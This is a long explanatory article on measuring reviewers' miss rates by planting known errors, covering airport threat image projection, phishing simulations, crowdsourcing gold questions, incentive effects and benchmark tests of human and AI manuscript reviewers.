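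Evidence from radiologists is mixed. Mammography specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The article summarizes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. The two settings may have differed in more than how common cancer was. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately radiologists detected disease.

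### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that searchers often saw the rare target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half of them could press another key during the next display to reverse their last answer:

| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
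|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, the people who could correct themselves reversed well over half of their misses without being told they were wrong, so many of the misses were slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence doesn't affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves. That is too strong, because each group had only ten people and misses still rose from 4% to 10%. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*.

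Hasty key presses also can't explain much when each item takes minutes to review. For a fast task like baggage screening, though, the experiment suggests that letting reviewers go back to the previous item would be an easy improvement. A tester should record both the original and the corrected answers, since only the corrected ones matter for the escape rate.

### Rare types of error

Reviewers can miss a type of error because it is rare, even if errors in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), analyzed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest objects may also have been less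 familiar to players or harder to see, which could explain some of the gap. A tester who plants only common types of error would not detect this weakness.

### How planting changes the miss rate

Planting errors makes errors more common, so it can lower the miss rate the tester is trying to measure. In one of the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, 81 students searched both with and without 50 planted displays. The planted displays raised the share of displays containing a target from 20% to 40%. In the ordinary displays, the students missed about 31% of the targets without planting and about 26% with it. A tester who measured the 26% rate and then stopped planting would underestimate the later miss rate by about five percentage points.

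Almost half the students received no feedback on the planted displays and couldn't tell them from ordinary ones, but planting still made these students better at finding the letter that the researchers planted most often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

They also suggest that it increased sensitivity, because hits rose without a rise in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that a small change in threshold would have been hard to detect. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, a shift large enough to produce the extra hits would have raised it to only about 1.6%. Their eye-tracking results are better evidence of increased sensitivity, since students looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

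Planting probably affects reviewers' expectations more at airports. Real guns and bombs are so rare that nearly all the threats a screener sees may be projected images. A TIP score therefore measures how well screeners detect threats when they expect one in about every 30 bags. If the system is off for months, as GAO found at some US airports, screeners may start missing more threats, and there will be no new scores to detect the change.

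Planting errors in almost every item could make reviewers look less likely to miss errors, and more likely to raise false alarms, than they are in ordinary work. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study in which searchers raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

### Varying the planting rate

A tester can measure the effect of planting by varying the rate. For example, a company could randomly assign periods of several weeks to rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, drawing the planted items from the same pool each time. Reviewers should know that the rate may change, but not when. Each period has to be long enough for them to adjust, and the tester should leave out results from the first days after each change.

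If the hit rate is about the same at all three planting rates, planting probably has little effect within that range. If the hit rate instead rises from 75% at the lowest planting rate to 80% at the middle one and 85% at the highest, reviewers are catching a larger share of errors because they meet more of them. If they also flag a larger share of unplanted items, part of the reason is probably a looser threshold.

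The tester would still have to guess the hit rate when no errors are planted. In this example, the hit rate falls by five percentage points each time errors become half as common. If real errors occur in one item in 800, three more halvings from 1% would bring the hit rate down to 60%. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, which fits this pattern, but the estimate is for a rate far below those tested and could easily be wrong.

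A more direct check is to stop planting test items for some periods and have a second team slowly recheck a random sample of the work from every period. The second team will miss some errors too, but if it is equally thorough throughout and doesn't know which period each item came from, its results can show whether more real errors escape in the periods without planting.

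## How many items to plant, and how to read a change over time

If reviewers miss 10% of planted items one year and 15% the next, they may have become less careful, but the difference could also be luck, or the second year's items may have been harder. Planting more items reduces the role of luck but doesn't make two sets of items equally hard.

### The precision of a single miss rate

If reviewers have a true miss rate *p* and see *n* planted items, their observed miss rate has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. A 95% interval contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate, *m*. Solving for the two ends, with *z* = 1.96, gives

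[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers miss 10 of 100 planted items, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is about 6% to 17%. If they miss 100 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%.

When a reviewer catches all *n* planted items, a simpler rule gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate *p*. The chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. A reviewer who catches all of 50 planted items could therefore still have a miss rate of 6%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication, when *n* is above 30.

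### Detecting a decline

To compare two periods with *n* planted items each, a manager can use

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a rise from 10% to 15%, *n* is about 680. An airport that projects threats into 2.9% of bags would need about 23,500 bags per period. A team that does 200 reviews a week, 2% of them planted, gets only four planted items a week:

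| Miss rate rises from 10% to | Planted items per period | Weeks per period |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,840 | 960 |
| 15% | 680 | 170 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 |
| 30% | 60 | 15 |

The team would therefore need more than three years of data from before the rise to 15%, and the same amount from after it. A manager who compared one quarter with the next would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the rise. If the team's record were long enough that it already knew its old miss rate, it would need only about 320 new items, but that would still take a year and a half.

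Managers may come across a much lower figure from crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people online to do small tasks and mix in "gold" questions with known answers. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied how many gold questions are enough in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. Their rule of thumb, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), is the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. For the team's 10,400 reviews a year, that would be about 100 planted items. But the rule is for combining workers' estimates of quantities such as prices, and 100 items a year are far too few to track a miss rate.

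### Shortening the wait

Four such teams could pool their results and complete a period in about ten months. But the pooled average can hide which reviewers have changed. If one of ten reviewers goes from missing 10% to missing 60% while the others stay at 10%, the overall rate rises to 15%, the same as if all ten had gone from 10% to 15%.

Pooling also helps less when many reviewers see the same few items. If 680 results come from 20 items, each shown to 34 reviewers, and results on the same item have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 4.3 times as large as it would be for independent results. The 680 results then give about as much precision as 160 independent ones.

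Raising the planting rate from 2% to 10% would be faster, giving the team 680 planted items in 34 weeks. But reviewers would spend a tenth of their time on planted items, the tester would have to make about 1,000 a year, and the higher prevalence could itself lower the miss rate.

Waiting longer requires no extra resources, but it delays any response and can make the change look smaller. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 15% halfway through the second period, that period's average is only 12.5%, and the chance of detecting a change with 680 items per period falls from 80% to about 31%.

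### Checking after every item

Instead of waiting for the end of a period, a tester can keep a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The score starts at zero, rises after each miss, falls after each hit, and never goes below zero. For an old miss rate *p* and a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a miss, the steps are

miss: + ln 2 − ln(1 + p)
hit: − ln(1 + p)

When *p* is 10%, a miss adds about 0.60 to the score and a hit subtracts about 0.10. The score tends to fall back to zero while reviewers miss 10% of items, and tends to rise if they miss 15%. The tester investigates when the score passes a limit. The choice of limit determines how often the chart raises a false alarm.

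In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) set several charts to raise a false alarm about once in 10,000 observations. The CUSUM chart detected a rise from 10% to 15% after 330 observations on average. A plot of the rate in successive groups of 100 took 400, as did a moving average that gives older results less weight. Much of the reduction from 680 items per period comes from assuming the old rate is known.

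At four planted items a week, it still takes about 19 months to plant 330. The team could accept more false alarms, since one per 10,000 items would mean one every 48 years. When Neuburger and colleagues used groups of 30 for the simple plot, false alarms came every 2,190 observations and the chart detected the rise after 270 observations.

*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a urology practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter, where the rate of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. The moving average detected the increase after 5.5 quarters, a patient-by-patient CUSUM after 6.7 and the simple plot after 23. The two studies differ on which chart is fastest. For a small team, the moving average has the advantage that people can read it directly as a miss rate.

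All these charts can also signal a change even when the reviewers haven't changed. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes that a standard CUSUM chart of surgical results may react to a change in the mix of patients. A chart of planted items can similarly react if the items become harder.

### Simulated phishing

Employers run into this problem when they send staff fake scam emails and record who clicks on the link. Each email is a planted item, and a click is a miss. An employer can collect thousands of results from a single email, but those results all depend on how convincing that email was.

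Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed eight monthly rounds of such emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Only 7.6% clicked on a message about enrolling for benefits, even though that topic is similar to vacation policy.

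The ten emails had click rates with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose an employer picks one email like these at random each month and sends it to every employee. The yearly average click rate would have a standard error of about 2.9 points from the choice of emails alone, and the difference between two yearly averages would have a standard error of about 4.1 points. So a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be due to the choice of emails, even with 20,000 employees.

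Slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show similar variation, with click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% in different exercises. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argue in *A Phish Scale* that managers should expect click rates to vary with the difficulty of the email, and introduce a way to rate that difficulty. The rater counts giveaway cues, such as spelling mistakes or a strange web address, and judges how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. An email with few cues and a plausible story is hard to detect. NIST suggests separate ratings for different kinds of job, since a fake invoice may be more convincing to an accountant than to a gardener.

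In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested the scale at a US financial technology company, where 12,511 employees each received one of 19 emails. The click rate was 7.0% for emails rated easy, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. At these rates, switching from 80% easy and 20% hard emails to the reverse would raise a company's overall click rate from 8.6% to 13.4% with no change in its staff. Rozema and Davis warn that a company could also meet a target click rate such as 2% by sending easy emails.

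The scale is a useful correction, but its three classes can't capture a range like the one at UC San Diego Health. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful now that AI can write scam emails without the traditional mistakes.

Both studies also tested whether training reduces clicks. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues found that employees whose clicks led to training had an average click rate 1.7 points lower than those whose clicks led to an error page. Rozema and Davis found no significant effect: trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%. But their untrained group had only 462 people, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5. Their result is compatible with the small benefit at UC San Diego Health.

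### Familiar items and new staff

Reviewers can score better because they have seen the items before. In crowdsourcing, workers flag gold questions that come from too small a pool. NIST lists similarity to an earlier exercise among the reasons for a misleadingly low click rate. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, nobody could tell how much of the four-year rise in hit rates was due to familiarity.

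Similar items don't always get easier. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 11.1 percentage points if both emails used the same forms of persuasion, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 4.1 points if the forms were entirely different. Some people may be susceptible to urgent messages, which would produce much the same pattern. Either way, the order in which an employer sends the emails can affect the trend.

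The same study shows why changes in staff matter. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, but that depends on which of their estimates is right, because they put the effect of the earlier click itself at 1.4 to 7.1 points. If lasting differences are large, turnover can move the average a lot. Suppose a fifth of employees click 30% of the time and the rest 5%, for an average of 10%. If the first group grows to two-fifths of the staff, the average rises to 15% even though no one's click rate has changed. Comparing only the people present in both periods would reveal this.

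Software can also change the measured results. Ho and colleagues had to discard clicks by Microsoft's automatic link checker, and an unopened email counts as a success. A change in email filters could therefore look like a change in employees' judgment.

### Anchor items

A tester can keep difficulty constant by reusing the same secret items, called anchors, in every period. If reviewers miss 10% of the anchors two years in a row but their miss rate on other planted items rises from 10% to 15%, the other items have probably become harder. If their miss rate on the anchors also rises to 15%, the reviewers have probably become worse.

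Anchors lose their value once reviewers recognize them. With ten reviewers, a tester can use each anchor ten times without showing it to anyone twice. The tester should also avoid telling reviewers which items were anchors. This secrecy isn't possible in threat image projection, because screeners learn immediately which threats were projected. To check for leaks, the tester can show the anchors to some newcomers of known skill. If nothing has leaked, they should find the anchors as hard as earlier newcomers did.

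Employers could rotate phishing emails in the same way. They would randomly divide employees into ten groups, send each group a different one of ten emails, and rotate the emails every month. Each month's average would cover the same ten emails, and nobody would receive any of them twice. Colleagues might still warn each other. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long program that randomly divided employees into 30 groups, partly to make such warnings less likely.

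Anchors don't reduce the number of results needed. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% using anchors alone, the team that plants four items a week would have to plant only anchors for more than three years in each period.

### Adjusting for difficulty

A tester who needs new items can sort them into difficulty classes beforehand and compare periods within each class:

| | Share missed | Share of items, year 1 | Share of items, year 2 |
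|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 5% | 75% | 50% |
| Hard items | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | | 10% | 15% |

Within each class, reviewers did equally well in both years, and the overall miss rate rose only because the tester planted more hard items. Weighting the second year's results by the first year's mix brings the rate back to 10%. The tester should assign items to classes using a pretest with other people. If the tester instead called an item hard because this year's reviewers missed it, a real decline in reviewers' performance would look like an increase in difficulty.

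A statistical model can estimate each item's difficulty separately. *Crowdsourcing Control* (2012) mentions several that do this while tracking the ability of individual workers. In a simple version,

ln[P/(1 − P)] = difficulty of the item − skill of the reviewer

where *P* is the chance of a miss. If an average reviewer misses 10% of one kind of item and 50% of another, a reviewer whose skill is one unit higher would miss about 4% and 27%. To follow a trend, the tester lets each reviewer's skill differ between periods. The estimated difficulties can also go into a CUSUM chart, so that missing an easy item raises the score more than missing a hard one.

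The model works only if some items appear in more than one period. If reviewers see only old items in the first year and only new ones in the second, a higher miss rate could come from harder items or worse reviewers. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the emails in different orders to four randomly chosen sets of employees, so many emails appeared in more than one month. Their model adjusted for the email, the month, the order and the employee's earlier failures, and allowed for lasting differences between employees. They found no significant link between clicking and the time since an employee's last annual security course.

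## Tying pay and appraisal to planted-item scores

An employer can use each reviewer's score to award bonuses, order retraining or dismiss people. This gives reviewers a reason to concentrate on work whose mistakes nobody would otherwise notice. It can also remove the worst reviewers. In a team of ten, replacing one person who misses 60% of errors with someone who misses 10% cuts the team's miss rate by five percentage points.

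Scores are also useful as feedback. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research in which feedback increased people's motivation, which improved their performance on cognitive tasks. But employers can tell reviewers their scores without tying pay to them.

When reviewers' pay depends on their planted-item scores, they may look mainly for errors that seem planted, flag nearly everything, or keep quiet about recognizing a test item. The people who run the tests can also have a stake in the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) report in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

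### Paying for one task among several

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom were interested in a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them, so a bonus affects how the worker divides their attention as well as how hard they work.

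Suppose a report contains 20 misspellings and 20 errors of reasoning, and each hour a reviewer spends on one kind halves the number of that kind still unfound. On a fixed wage, the reviewer works for four hours and divides them evenly, as the employer asks. A bonus for catching planted errors persuades the reviewer to work for six. The result depends on what the tester plants:

| | Hours on misspellings | Hours on reasoning | Planted errors caught | Real errors missed |
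|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, both kinds planted | 2 | 2 | 75% | 10 |
| Bonus, only misspellings planted | 6 | 0 | 98% | 20 |
| Bonus, both kinds planted | 3 | 3 | 88% | 5 |

The bonus doubles the number of missed errors when only misspellings are planted, despite producing an excellent score, and halves it when both kinds of error are planted.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in an extreme case, where the work is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task, and workers care how much effort they make but not how they divide it. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, would then draw all their effort to that task. The proof also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, so it doesn't apply to reviewers who would do nothing on a fixed wage.

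When the two tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worthwhile. The model gives the best bonus per point of score as

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the random variation in the score.

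If C₁₂ is large, the second term in the numerator grows and the bonus should shrink, possibly to zero. If C₁₂ is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the bonus should be larger. For example, reading more slowly might help a reviewer find both kinds of error. Planted errors that nobody can tell from real ones link the two tasks even more closely, because reviewers can't work on one without working on the other.

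A noisy score justifies only a weak incentive because noise increases the denominator. Suppose the tasks don't affect each other and rσ²C₁₁ is 1, so that noise halves the best bonus. Planting four times as many items would cut σ² to a quarter and raise the best bonus from 50% to 80% of its noise-free level.

### Pay cuts at an Italian airport

Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many European airports, screeners who score low on threat image projection (TIP) must retrain and then pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before they resume screening.

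In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) describes what happened when a security company at an Italian airport began docking pay. Bassetti spent 13 months there from April 2013, watching screeners at work, and later interviewed 24 of them.

The screeners recognized some projected images from memory. They spotted others because the brightness was slightly different at the edges, or because the object didn't suit the bag or the passenger. When an image appeared, the screener would show it to nearby colleagues so that they could recognize it next time, even if they didn't know what it was. One screener caught an image that she and a colleague both knew as "the three balls", but she could only guess that the balls might be bombs. The software would have recorded a hit, but she might not have recognized the same objects in a different arrangement.

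In autumn 2013, the company responsible for the X-ray equipment installed a new image library. The old one had mostly shown dangerous objects such as guns and bomb parts. The new one also contained many nail files and bottles of liquid, some small enough for passengers to carry. At the same time, the screeners' employer began punishing anyone whose monthly hit rate was below 80%, with unpaid extra hours, a pay cut or both. The three best screeners each received a €50 fuel voucher.

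Screeners responded by pressing the TIP button for nearly every container except trays of shoes or laptops. The false presses stopped the belt and made the lines longer, but they didn't lower a screener's hit rate. A screener who recognizes 70% of the projected items and presses the button at random for half of the rest will score 85%. Colleagues had previously seen frequent false presses as a sign of inexperience, but now even the local manager approved of them.

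The screeners didn't regard this as cheating. They said wondering whether every ordinary object was a projection distracted them from real threats. "But then you forget the knife!" one told Bassetti. By pressing the button, they could find out at once whether the object was real and get on with the search.

The screeners also photographed images they thought unfair and showed one another their warning letters. After they complained to the labor inspectorate, the company replaced the penalties with two extra hours of training for low scorers. The button-pressing continued. The scores still mattered for a test screeners had to pass every three years, and the library still contained the ordinary objects.

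Since the new library and the penalties were introduced at the same time, we can't tell how much of the change was due to money. We also can't tell from an ethnography whether the screeners missed more real weapons. But this one is good evidence that a hit rate can become almost meaningless when reviewers have a strong reason to raise it and false alarms have no consequences for them.

The screeners also reasonably objected that the monthly percentage ignored how much time each of them had spent at the monitor. Suppose a screener with a true hit rate of 85% sees 58 projected images a month, about the average at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Chance alone would put this screener below 80% in about 15% of months, and the probability of that happening at least once in a year is 86%. With 200 images a month, the monthly risk would fall to about 2%. A screener with a true hit rate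 of 75% who saw 58 images a month would escape punishment in about 18% of months.

### Where the 46% estimate comes from

Forensic scientists have cited a more encouraging figure. Hundl and colleagues and Neuman and colleagues both write that blind testing can reduce error rates by up to 46%, depending on bias and the penalties test-takers face. They attribute the figure to an analysis of proficiency testing, which sounds like a study of real laboratories.

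In an economics experiment by Cowan and Koppl (2011), *An experimental study of blind proficiency tests in forensic science*, participants played a game for money. "Senders", who stood in for forensic laboratories, reported information to "receivers", who stood in for judges or juries. The researchers gave senders a financial reason to report inaccurately. In some sessions, they also audited reports at random with a 10% probability and penalized senders for inaccurate ones.

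In one version, an inaccurate report earned a sender 25 cents more than an accurate one if there was no audit, but $5.25 less if there was. With a 10% chance of an audit, inaccuracy lost the sender an average of 30 cents (0.9 × $0.25 − 0.1 × $5.25). With other payoffs, it gained the sender an average of 15 cents, so a sender who cared only about money would still have reported inaccurately. The researchers found that the penalty had to be large compared with the payoff for audits to work. The audits reduced senders' error rates by at most 46% and receivers' by at most 26%.

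The 46% reduction measures how people in a game responded to fines. It is also the largest reduction the researchers found, so it isn't typical even of the game. The result may be relevant to laboratories where examiners feel pressure to help the police, because a fine can deter someone from slanting a report. It doesn't show that a fine would help an honest examiner who can't tell whether two bullets came from the same gun, or that blind tests reduce errors when they carry no penalty. Cowan and Koppl conclude only that such testing has the potential to reduce forensic errors.

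Rewards may be less dependable than penalties. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, ran an online experiment with random audits. Small chances of a large reward for honesty worked when combined with punishments, but small rewards had no effect or backfired. This is a reason to doubt the value of a small reward such as a fuel voucher, although the experiment tested honesty rather than attentiveness.

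### Hidden questions in paid data labeling

When companies pay people online to label images or text, a worker who gets too many of the hidden "gold" questions wrong may lose access to the job or go unpaid. A bad gold question can therefore cost a careful worker money.

A company can have its own experts answer a sample of questions, or use questions on which several earlier workers agreed. Relying on agreement is cheaper, but it favors easy questions and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose three workers independently answer a tricky yes-or-no question that only 40% of workers get right. If all three agree, they are wrong 77% of the time. When they are wrong, anyone who later answers the question correctly loses credit for it.

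Workers can also find the hidden questions by comparing which questions they were given, because a small set of gold questions is reused across many people. For example, a job might have 200 workers, 20,000 images that each need labels from three people, and 100 gold images, of which each worker sees a random 20. Each gold image then goes to about 40 workers. Since no ordinary image goes to more than three, any image that four workers have seen must be a gold one.

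If 20 of the workers shared lists of what they had seen, they would identify about 59 of the 100 gold images this way. If all the questions were yes-or-no, a worker who knew those answers and guessed on everything else would score about 80% on the gold images and 50% on the real work. Randomizing the order wouldn't help. The company would have to show each gold image to at most three people, which would take more than 1,300 gold images instead of 100.

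### Choosing the consequences

Before a score affects one person, the employer should know how precise it is. Buser and colleagues give the standard error of an individual's score as

SE = σ√(1 − r)

where σ is the standard deviation of everyone's scores and *r* is their reliability. If σ is 6 percentage points, a reliability of 0.7 gives a margin of error of about 6.4 points, and a reliability of 0.9 gives one of 3.7. A reviewer who scores 75% is clearly below an 80% threshold only in the second case.

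A low score can also lead to a second test instead of a punishment, as it does under the European rules. If a good screener has a 15% chance of failing each test by bad luck, and the tests are independent, the chance of failing both is about 2%. But the second test is usually announced, so a capable screener who doesn't pay attention at work could pass it and then go back to being inattentive.

Counting false alarms would remove the incentive to flag everything. Suppose a reviewer earns *g* for each planted error caught and loses *l* for flagging a planted sound item. For an item that has a chance *p* of being faulty, flagging pays when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, which means that

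p > l/(g + l)

If a reviewer earns 50 cents for each correct flag and loses 5 cents for each false alarm, they should flag anything with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being faulty. The employer can set the two amounts to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Reviewers will respond as intended only if they can't tell which items are planted.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and to offer stronger incentives only to the first. For example, one reviewer could check spelling and units for a bonus while another checks the reasoning for a fixed wage. This prevents the bonus from drawing attention away from the reasoning, although the second reviewer's performance remains unmeasured.

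Paying a team by its combined score reduces the role of luck, because ten reviewers together see ten times as many planted items as one. It also weakens the incentive, because the effort of each of the ten moves the score only a tenth as much. Team scores are probably more useful for finding problems with training, staffing or time pressure than for setting pay.

Finally, the employer can use separate items for training and for appraisal. Training items should come with immediate feedback, and the results should go only to the reviewer. Appraisal items should stay secret, as anchor items do. Splitting the items makes appraisal slower. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 projected threats in half a year. Suppose a fifth of those were for appraisal, and the images were hard enough that about 100 gave a reliability of 0.7. Appraisal scores would then take about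 nine months to reach that reliability and about 15 months to reach 0.8.

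## Planted errors in scientific manuscripts: human and AI reviewers

Most journal referees never receive a score, so editors don't know how many errors referees miss. Medical journals have tried to find out by sending referees papers with deliberately added errors. Researchers now use the same method to test AI systems that review papers.

### Three experiments on journal referees

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment and sent it to the referees of an emergency medicine journal. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a real paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted. In the largest experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) added the same number of errors to each of three published papers. Not all of the 607 *BMJ*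 referees who took part reviewed all three, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, reports between 418 and 522 referees per paper.

| | Reports | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About 3.4 of the major ones |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 of the major ones |

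The referees therefore missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of these errors. Even two referees, each with an independent 29% chance of catching any given error, would together catch only about 50%. The true figure is probably lower, because both tend to catch the easy errors.

In the migraine paper, 68% of referees missed the fact that the results didn't support the conclusions. Schroter and colleagues' referees most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

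The *BMJ* experiment also tested training (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

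The untrained group averaged about 2.6 on the first paper, 2.1 on the second and 2.7 on the third, perhaps because the papers weren't equally hard. Without that group for comparison, the benefit on the second paper would have looked much smaller. Training did little for the overall quality of the reports. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four trials with 616 referees, found no effect on quality, though its estimate is imprecise.

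### What referees see and what they report

A referee may notice more errors than they write down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly refereed a paper with eight planted errors in a *BMJ* experiment, presumably the one by Godlee and colleagues. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. Even if all three were planted, she would have scored only three out of eight, although she had told the editors enough to reject the paper.

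Stopping early can't explain all the misses, because referees who thought a paper publishable had no such reason to stop, yet they reported the fewest errors. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, referees who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who wanted revisions and 17% for those who recommended acceptance. In the *BMJ* experiment, over 60% of the referees who rejected a paper identified the biased randomization, compared with under 40% of the others.

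Schroter and colleagues told their referees that the papers were part of a study. Some referees found the originals by searching, guessed that someone had corrupted the versions they were reviewing, and looked harder for errors. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, one of five groups didn't know about the study, and the groups' scores didn't differ significantly. But the researchers had only 221 reports, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

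A paper's findings can also affect how many errors referees catch. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 referees of two orthopedic journals reviewed a trial report. The report had two versions, identical except that one described a positive result and the other described no difference between treatments. Referees detected more errors in the version with no difference.

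*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used real errors instead of planted ones. 260 readers looked for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published heart study, such as a percentage that is impossible in a group of 200 patients. The readers missed 95.3% of the 39 known contradictions, and 62% of the readers found none.

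This comparison doesn't show that real errors are harder to find than planted ones. Half the readers were medical students, and they typically spent 20 minutes on the task, while the *BMJ* referees spent nearly two hours on each paper. The list of contradictions may also be incomplete, since the readers found two beyond the 37 the researchers already knew about.

### The same test for AI reviewers

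Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and tested it on altered copies of five papers they had helped write. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used psychology papers, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning.

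| | Papers | Errors planted | Caught by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 | 90 | 60% (only one system tested) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in the main comparison | Four kinds | 72% |
| Litvak | 10 | 100 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | 177 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | 180 | 81% |

Hit rates varied widely between systems. The worst performer in Litvak's study, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30 of the 100 errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

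The instructions also affected how many errors were caught. The coding agent Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short request and 61.0% with a long list of things to check. A journal that changes its instructions therefore needs to test its AI reviewer again.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of subtlety. Citation errors, for example, ranged from a slightly misquoted number to a wrongly attributed method to a reversed conclusion. Detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant, but the strongest systems still caught 57–73% of the subtle ones.

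Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest kind to find. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, must fetch and read the cited papers, and it caught 47% of these errors. No other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have fetched the papers, but never did. In machine learning, several systems caught nearly 60% of citation errors without fetching the papers, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

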